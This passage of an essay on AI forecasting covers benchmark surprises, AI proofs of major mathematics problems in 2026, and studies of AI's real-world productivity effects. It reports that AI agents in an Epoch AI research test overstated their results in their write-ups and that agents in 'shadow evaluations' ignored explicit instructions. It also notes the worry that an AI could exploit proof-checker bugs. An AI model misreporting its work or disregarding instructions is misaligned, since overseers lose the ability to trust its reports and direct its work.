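Since 2021 forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, sometimes by a wide margin. Whether this shows a general bias depends first on how many of the surprises were independent. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. That would still be surprising, but it would not prove a deep flaw in how people think about AI.

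Statisticians have a rough formula for this. If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are closely related. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, five questions would be worth about 1.2. The contests also overlap, since MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's and the 2022 tournament. A critic who counts every missed benchmark as a separate mistake is counting some of the same surprises several times.

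The choice of questions also affects whether forecasts turn out too high or too low. Researchers usually build a benchmark for something that AI does badly but might soon do well, and developers then work to raise the score. A record score also cannot fall. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecast for MATH was 12.7% and the record was already 6.9%, so the forecast could be at most about 6 percentage points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Proper scoring of probabilities corrects for this, but a list of "predicted" and "actual" scores does not. Questions about technologies that people expected to spread quickly, such as hydrogen and carbon capture, produced forecasts that were too high.

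Who makes the forecasts also matters. The AI Digest respondents were mostly followers of a publication about AI progress who already expected HLMI soon, and their benchmark forecasts were close on average. The superforecasters of 2022 were generalists, and their forecasts were much too low. But the two groups forecast different benchmarks in different years, and the AI Digest respondents already knew about ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the earlier misses, so their accuracy is only weak evidence that enthusiasts understand AI better. Some forecasters also improved quickly once they had seen how wrong they could be, as in Steinhardt's second year, though LEAP's recent errors suggest that others have not.

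A more basic difficulty is that benchmark scores can improve faster than the ability they are supposed to represent. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. When METR tested abilities closer to research judgement in its November update, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work.

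Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest claim of this kind. He used that index to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. From his reading of OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, he put the horizon for real work there at roughly 12 minutes, about 133 times shorter. The comparison is rough, since the first number is inferred rather than measured and the two numbers may come from different models. Some of the tasks that staff give to AI may also be impossible for anyone. But even if Naam's estimates are off by a factor of five, the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours would be too low for METR's benchmark and too high for the work that OpenAI's staff could reliably hand over.

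## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026: one field where both errors were made

Between 2024 and 2026, some people overstated AI's mathematical ability and others badly underestimated it, sometimes within a few months of each other. They made these errors even though mathematics should be one of the easier fields in which to judge AI, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Most of the argument concerned two sets of open problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of questions, some much harder than others. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

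### Claims made before the results

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting an ambition to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed is one of the Millennium Prize problems and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus had a point about the models of the day, which had hardly any record of solving research problems, but hoping to solve a problem is different from claiming to be able to solve it already.

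In early 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Press reports later suggested that he meant the one about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The model had actually found solutions that were already in the literature, which is useful but not the same as solving an open problem. Rivals, including Hassabis, mocked the claim and Weil took the post down, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. Weil could have caught the error by checking what GPT-5 had found, so this was hype rather than a reasonable mistake.

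The evidence was still mixed in early 2026. In January OpenAI and the startup Harmonic said their systems had together solved an Erdős problem. Some mathematicians replied that the solution was not very different from earlier human work, as Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Another group of mathematicians tested AI with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research. The models they tried produced confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed, according to Scientific American.

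OpenAI first said that an unreleased model had probably solved six of the ten problems, then reduced this to at least five, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. The company had again claimed slightly too much. But five was still well above what public models could do, so anyone who judged AI by those models underestimated what it could do.

### A superforecaster's estimate

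In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

He began with the wording. AI would count as having substantially assisted if five expert mathematicians agreed that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. "Solved" meant that the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution. Mayland looked up the institute's rules and found three conditions:

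1. A qualifying outlet has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.

The second condition almost settled the question for 2027, because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Even then, the institute would have had to approve it as soon as the two years ended. The institute's announcement on the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication.

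Next he looked for a base rate. One solution in the 25 years since 2000 would imply about an 18% chance of another in any five-year period:

1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 0.18

Mayland thought this was too generous, because the problems are much older than the prize. He put their average age at roughly 100 years. One solution in 7 × 100 = 700 problem-years would give the remaining six problems only a 4% chance over five years:

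1 − e^(−6 × 5/700) ≈ 0.04

The lower figure is flawed, though, because it includes the years before 2000. The institute chose these problems in 2000 because nobody had solved them, so the earlier years were bound to contain no solutions. The first estimate is fairer, but both measure how fast people solve such problems without AI, and the forecast was about AI.

Mayland was unsure how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks. The hardest FrontierMath problems seemed closer to the prize problems than olympiad questions did, but the prize problems require intense thought over very long periods. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that people had failed to solve for a century was therefore not necessarily as hard for a machine.

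Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast the most. He had to decide whether it was a serious estimate or a chief executive's exaggeration, and he gave it considerable weight. He also considered it quite likely that very powerful AI would exist by 2040.

Finally he did a **pre-mortem**, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and works out why. He imagined either that he had overestimated how difficult the problems were for AI, or that he had believed too much of the hype and bigger models and new designs had disappointed. He thought the first was more likely, because DeepMind was already using AI on mathematics and the AI would not get worse. Taken literally, that was a reason to raise his forecast further.

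He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For 2030, the median expert on the panel gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%. Mayland suggested that some panelists had never seen Hassabis's remark, and that the institute's rules had put others off.

The second explanation makes the panel's numbers hard to interpret. For a given deadline,

P(yes) = P(AI solves a problem in time) × P(the institute accepts it by the deadline, if AI does)

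If a panelist thought the second probability was 50%, an answer of 20% would imply a 40% chance that AI would do the mathematics. We can't tell from the published median which part panelists doubted.

Forecasters on Metaculus were not much bolder, though they answered a different question: *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Around November 2025, they put the probability at 38%. On related questions, the median date for the next solution to any of the problems was September 2031, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was December 2059.

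### The unit distance problem

AI's first major result came in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. If the neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, the grid has 268, because two points are now one unit apart when they are separated by five steps along a row or column, or by three steps in one direction and four in the other.

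Erdős showed that a careful choice of spacing does slightly better than the simple grid as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. In symbols, if u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, however small,

u(n) < n^(1+ε) once n is large enough

Most experts agreed with him, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI gave the conjecture to an unreleased language model trained for general reasoning, and the model disproved it using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine called the disproof the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. People used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and mathematicians substantially improved on the result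 within weeks.

Like Weil's mistaken claim seven months earlier, the announcement came from OpenAI and was about Erdős's problems. Anyone who had decided in October to ignore OpenAI's claims about those problems would have dismissed a real breakthrough. OpenAI's record was a good reason to check the new claim, and this time the company published a proof that others could check.

OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, as eWeek notes in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The disproof alone therefore does not show how often such a model succeeds, since that also depends on how many problems it failed to solve. But one success was enough to refute the claim that AI could not do original mathematics.

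### The Navier-Stokes equations

The Navier-Stokes problem is about whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by the density), ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. If the motion starts smoothly, can the speed somewhere become infinite within a finite time? No real fluid could do this, so if it happened in the equations, they would no longer describe a real fluid.

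On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the answer is yes. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a new model, in training since 28 August, found the proof:

1. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones.
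2. They also gave it some easier problems. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together for about 50 hours, solved one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. This surprised the researchers.
3. They moved copies that had been working on other prize problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They also collected the best ideas from each group of copies and passed them to the others.
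5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 copies had a proof. Another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, more than the $1 million prize. OpenAI will not claim the prize.

The rumours about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were exaggerated. The two had used AI to solve a version of the Euler problem, but no prize problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the effort, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as Axios reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from his private work with its tools. OpenAI denied using that work, but said it couldn't rule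 out that anonymised data from his work had helped to improve its models.

Humans did much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one that breaks down, but the force they needed was not smooth. Both AI projects relied heavily on this approach, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A forecaster who had followed their papers would have known that this problem was much closer to a solution than its 90-year history suggested. Averaging over all the prize problems hides differences in how close each one is to being solved.

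OpenAI's solution relies on the force f, so it leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. The institute's official description gives four versions of the problem. Two require a proof that solutions always stay smooth with no outside force. The other two require an example of a solution that breaks down, and they allow a smooth force. OpenAI proved both of these. Many experts had thought of the problem without the force, and some may call the solution a loophole, as Scientific American points out in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. But forecasts should be judged by the question as written, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

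Hassabis's remark now looks much better than it probably sounded in early 2025. The solution came about two months after the middle of 2026, when the year and a half ended. It solved the problem he reportedly had in mind, although a rival company found it. His "might" was too vague to score, but Mayland was right to take him seriously.

### Solved, but not yet accepted

LEAP's question for 2027 will still almost certainly resolve "no", because nobody published a solution by the end of 2025, so none can meet the two-year rule in time. If it does, Mayland's 2% forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who correctly foresaw that AI would solve a problem by 2027, but answered 80% without having read the rules, will score 0.64.

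The outcome for 2030 is uncertain. If a journal publishes the Navier-Stokes proof in early 2027, Mayland's reading of the rules would let the institute accept it in early 2029. If the process takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the date will be 2034. AFP's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which the two years begin only once mathematicians have accepted the solution, and the institute then appoints a committee. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the process "deliberately unhurried".

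| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The panel could therefore beat Mayland even though AI made faster progress than most of its members probably expected. They would then score well for predicting how slowly a committee works. The rule is useful because many claimed solutions to famous problems turn out to be wrong. But a question about what AI can do would be better with two parts, one that resolves when independent experts or proof checkers confirm a solution, and one that resolves when the institute accepts it.

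### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the points where the function is zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √x. For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, and √x is only 10¹².

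On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, almost all from a single copy of a model given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). One result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, showed that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that they are less than 1/2 away. In the example above, the new result limits the error to about 10²¹, which is a great advance but still far from 10¹².

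On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he guided Claude to a promising approach based on a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was therefore a collaboration in which a human expert chose the direction.

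The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after four checks:

- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
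- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check addresses a worry that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Errors in Lean have let people "prove" that 0 = 1, and an AI could exploit such an error. But two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

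Hardly anyone expected this so soon. The median Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a few days before the announcement. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's users may have expected an earlier date. The median also doesn't show how much probability they gave to 2026, so it isn't enough on its own to score their forecasts. But it was far off, and October's partial result should have moved it more.

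Aaronson drew the right lesson from that result. When someone asked him at a dinner the night before the announcement whether a proof was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. A few people were bolder, including a commenter on his blog who claims to have bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

Claude did badly as a forecaster. When someone asked it how likely such a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its log score was 7.6, compared with 0.69 for an answer of 50%. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about such an unlikely event when it may already have happened. The experts in Grace's 2022 survey may have made a similar mistake about milestones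 that AI had already reached.

### The swing on P versus NP

The proof also changed expectations about P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem. That problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. On a real-money prediction market, the implied chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week.

Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new odds for 2028. He objected more to the market's odds for other dates. He thought the 16% chance that someone would settle the problem and have the answer verified within the next 37 days was too high, and that the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

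A simple calculation supports him on the 37 days. If the chance per day were constant and came to 50% over the 402 days until the start of 2028, it would be only about 6% over the first 37:

1 − 0.5^(37/402) ≈ 0.06

If AI keeps improving, the chance per day should be even lower at first and higher later.

It is harder to decide whether the jump to 50% was justified. Moving from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so by Bayes' rule the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is about to be solved as it would be otherwise. That is a lot to infer from one result, especially since a method that works on prime numbers may be useless for questions about computation. But if the right probability beforehand had been 15%, a factor of about six would have been enough to justify 50%, so part of the jump may have corrected an earlier underestimate.

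### What the proofs show about general intelligence

Mathematics suits the way companies now train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of problems and a program rewards it for right answers. Metz notes that this is hard to do in creative writing, philosophy or ethics, where people can't easily define what is right.

Automatic checking also helps after training. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed once in 1,000 times, independently of each other. In 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

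1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

and a proof checker can identify the successful attempt. A business that asked for 10,000 marketing plans would have no such program, so it could not tell which of them was the good one. In First Proof, the public models' confident proofs were wrong eight times out of ten, which would be a hopeless record for unchecked work.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct but not whether the result is new, so it could not have prevented Weil's mistake in 2025. It also does not make a proof understandable. Buckmaster called the first AI proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*,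 reports that mathematicians found the Navier-Stokes solution similarly uninformative. The mathematician Terence Tao compares such proofs to having a machine lift your weights at the gym. Mathematicians did, however, learn enough from the unit distance result to improve it within weeks.

The proofs reveal more about general intelligence than Deep Blue's victory at chess did, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the model that solved the unit distance problem was trained for general reasoning. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also pointed out that many people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of very advanced AI, so enthusiasts did not pick it as an easy test after the fact. The hypothesis may simply have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes a reply to this from Nate Soares, who worries that much more efficient ways to build AI may also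 turn out to be easier to find than expected.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI itself. Häggström agrees that mathematical ability overlaps heavily with the ability to do AI research. This is plausible for some of that research, because a program can measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate. But experiments on large models can take weeks and be expensive, and a higher benchmark score doesn't show that a model is better as conclusively as a checked proof shows that a theorem is true. Progress in AI research could therefore be fast but still slower than in mathematics.

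Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to qualify a system as AGI under any of the definitions considered earlier. The proof would be a feat on the level of Legg's "full AGI", but the system could still fail his test for "minimal AGI" because of a single ordinary task.

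## Controlled experiments and real use: does ability turn into results?

A forecaster can correctly predict what an AI system will be able to do and still be wrong about its effects. People have to buy the system, trust it, get permission to use it and change how they work, and each of these can take years. Programming is the best place to study the gap between ability and results, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do.

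### METR's trial with experienced programmers

By early 2025 the best models could solve more than half of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, so one might have expected them to save programmers a lot of time. METR tested this between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. The trial went as follows:

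1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer recorded the screen while working, and reported the total time, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

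Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several small ones. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

They also adjusted for task difficulty. The table shows what each group expected or believed, and what METR found, for a task that takes an hour without AI.

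| Estimate | Change in time | One-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so AI probably did slow these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and doing the work hardly corrected that mistake. Anyone who relied on their reports would have concluded that AI was saving them time. METR (2026) has since surveyed people about the value of AI tools, and warns that they have difficulty answering such quantitative questions accurately.

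Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the AI's poor reliability, as developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The AI also did worse in large, complex projects and lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The developers knew the code so well that they needed less help, and they were too optimistic about when AI would be useful. Waiting for the AI took up only 4% of their time.

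The trial is therefore evidence about both the AI and the setting. Becker and colleagues caution that programmers working on small new projects, or on code they don't know, might have gained a lot. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's account, adds that newer models already needed much less guidance and that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

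### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

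Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for three out of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. It saves 1.5 hours out of ten, or 15%. But if a developer withholds those three tasks from the experiment, the experiment will measure no time saved.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. This suggests that the effect need not be enormous even after accounting for the missing data, but no reanalysis can reveal much about people who never took part.

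Another method is to estimate how long engineers would have needed to write the same code without AI. It has the opposite bias. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

The 2025 slowdown is out of date as a measure of current tools. The finding about self-reports remains more relevant, because newer models don't make it easier for people to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

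### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before adding them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used data on 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer completed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company met its target in the tenth month.

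To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use, to about 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time, and may have come from AI too, for instance through better models, or from something else. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. Even the lower figure is less certain than one from a randomised trial, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

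People who have to hit a target may also find ways to hit it without doing more work. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. None of this shows how valuable the additional code was.

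Project age may help explain why these results differ from those of METR's trial. AI use raised output by 44% in the company's newer projects, but by only 12% in those from before 2022, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The projects in METR's trial were ten years old on average.

The extra code also had to be reviewed. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. So the company kept up partly by having people check less. Code that nobody understands may cause trouble only years later, and a count of reversed changes would not show that.

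### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects further, from the first lines of code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: the first completes code as the programmer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

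| Weekly output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the rise in commits and assumed releases would rise as much would have overestimated the growth in releases by a factor of six.

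Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. In a standard form, the model is

Y = (θX^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the output of a stage, X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, all relative to their levels before AI. The weight θ says how much X matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily more of X can make up for a lack of H. Demirer and colleagues estimate that θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If human effort stays the same (H = 1) and the supply of code becomes unlimited, Y approaches

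0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

An infinite amount of free code would then raise the output of the next stage by only 59%.

The limit applies to tools that only write code. Second-generation tools raised the number of files changed by 187%, far above the limit, because they also do some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI takes over more of the process. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer advises companies not to wait for this. They could make teams smaller and move people to later stages, such as releasing and maintaining products.

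Users are another bottleneck. Developers published about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the 2025 surge. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps during the first three months after release in any of the app stores they studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to find the good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

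The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer et al. found that the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose sharply among its earliest users when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out. They attribute most of the growth to better models. He et al. found that the gain grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of three new releases. But hardly any non-users remained by then, so this comparison is weak. The disagreement matters for forecasting because effects should follow soon after new abilities appear if better models are the main cause, but will lag if people need practice.

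### Can AI do AI research on its own?

Research is a harder test than programming, because it requires coming up with an idea as well as carrying it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

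OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company that judged its automated researchers by their own reports would have been badly misled, much as METR would have been if it had relied on its developers' reports. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

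This is good evidence that the two models could not reliably replace a strong research team, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical one. Epoch AI chose the human method after it had succeeded, and most research teams with the same budget would probably also have failed to match it. The test also covers only one invention.

A second test gave similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the same questions as studies that researchers have not yet published. The agents did all the engineering for two such studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to have their work reviewed and how long the paper could be.

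AI agents do better when they only have to improve a number. Prime Intellect had them compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and one other model did far better than the rest, although Claude Fable 5 had scored only 2% on Epoch AI's test. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method. The forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027 therefore depends on AI improving rapidly at the kind of work it has so far done worst.

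### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His advice depended on a forecast about jobs as well as one about software.

The forecast about software was partly right, since programs now match or beat specialists at finding certain problems in certain kinds of scan. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. This reduced readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers than those who worked without the software. But the trial tested software that helps radiologists, so it does not show that software could replace them.

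The implied forecast about jobs was wrong. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. The Mayo Clinic, which uses a lot of AI, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out some procedures themselves. If reading takes up a fraction f of their time and software makes it s times as fast, the number of patients that each radiologist can handle rises by a factor of

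1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans. Software that read every scan instantly would then only double the number of patients each radiologist could handle. If doctors order twice as many scans because each one is quicker and cheaper, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before. Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, and most approved programs look for only one or a few conditions.

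Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his forecast about software, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice in 2016, they would have started to run short around 2021. Software may still reduce the number of radiologists one day, but stopping training in 2016 would still have been a mistake.

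### Self-driving cars

Companies made even more definite promises about cars that drive themselves.

| Promise | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's president, John Zimmer: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2016 | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them |
| Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals, for ride services | 2016 | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
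| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in one city in 2025, with staff in the cars |

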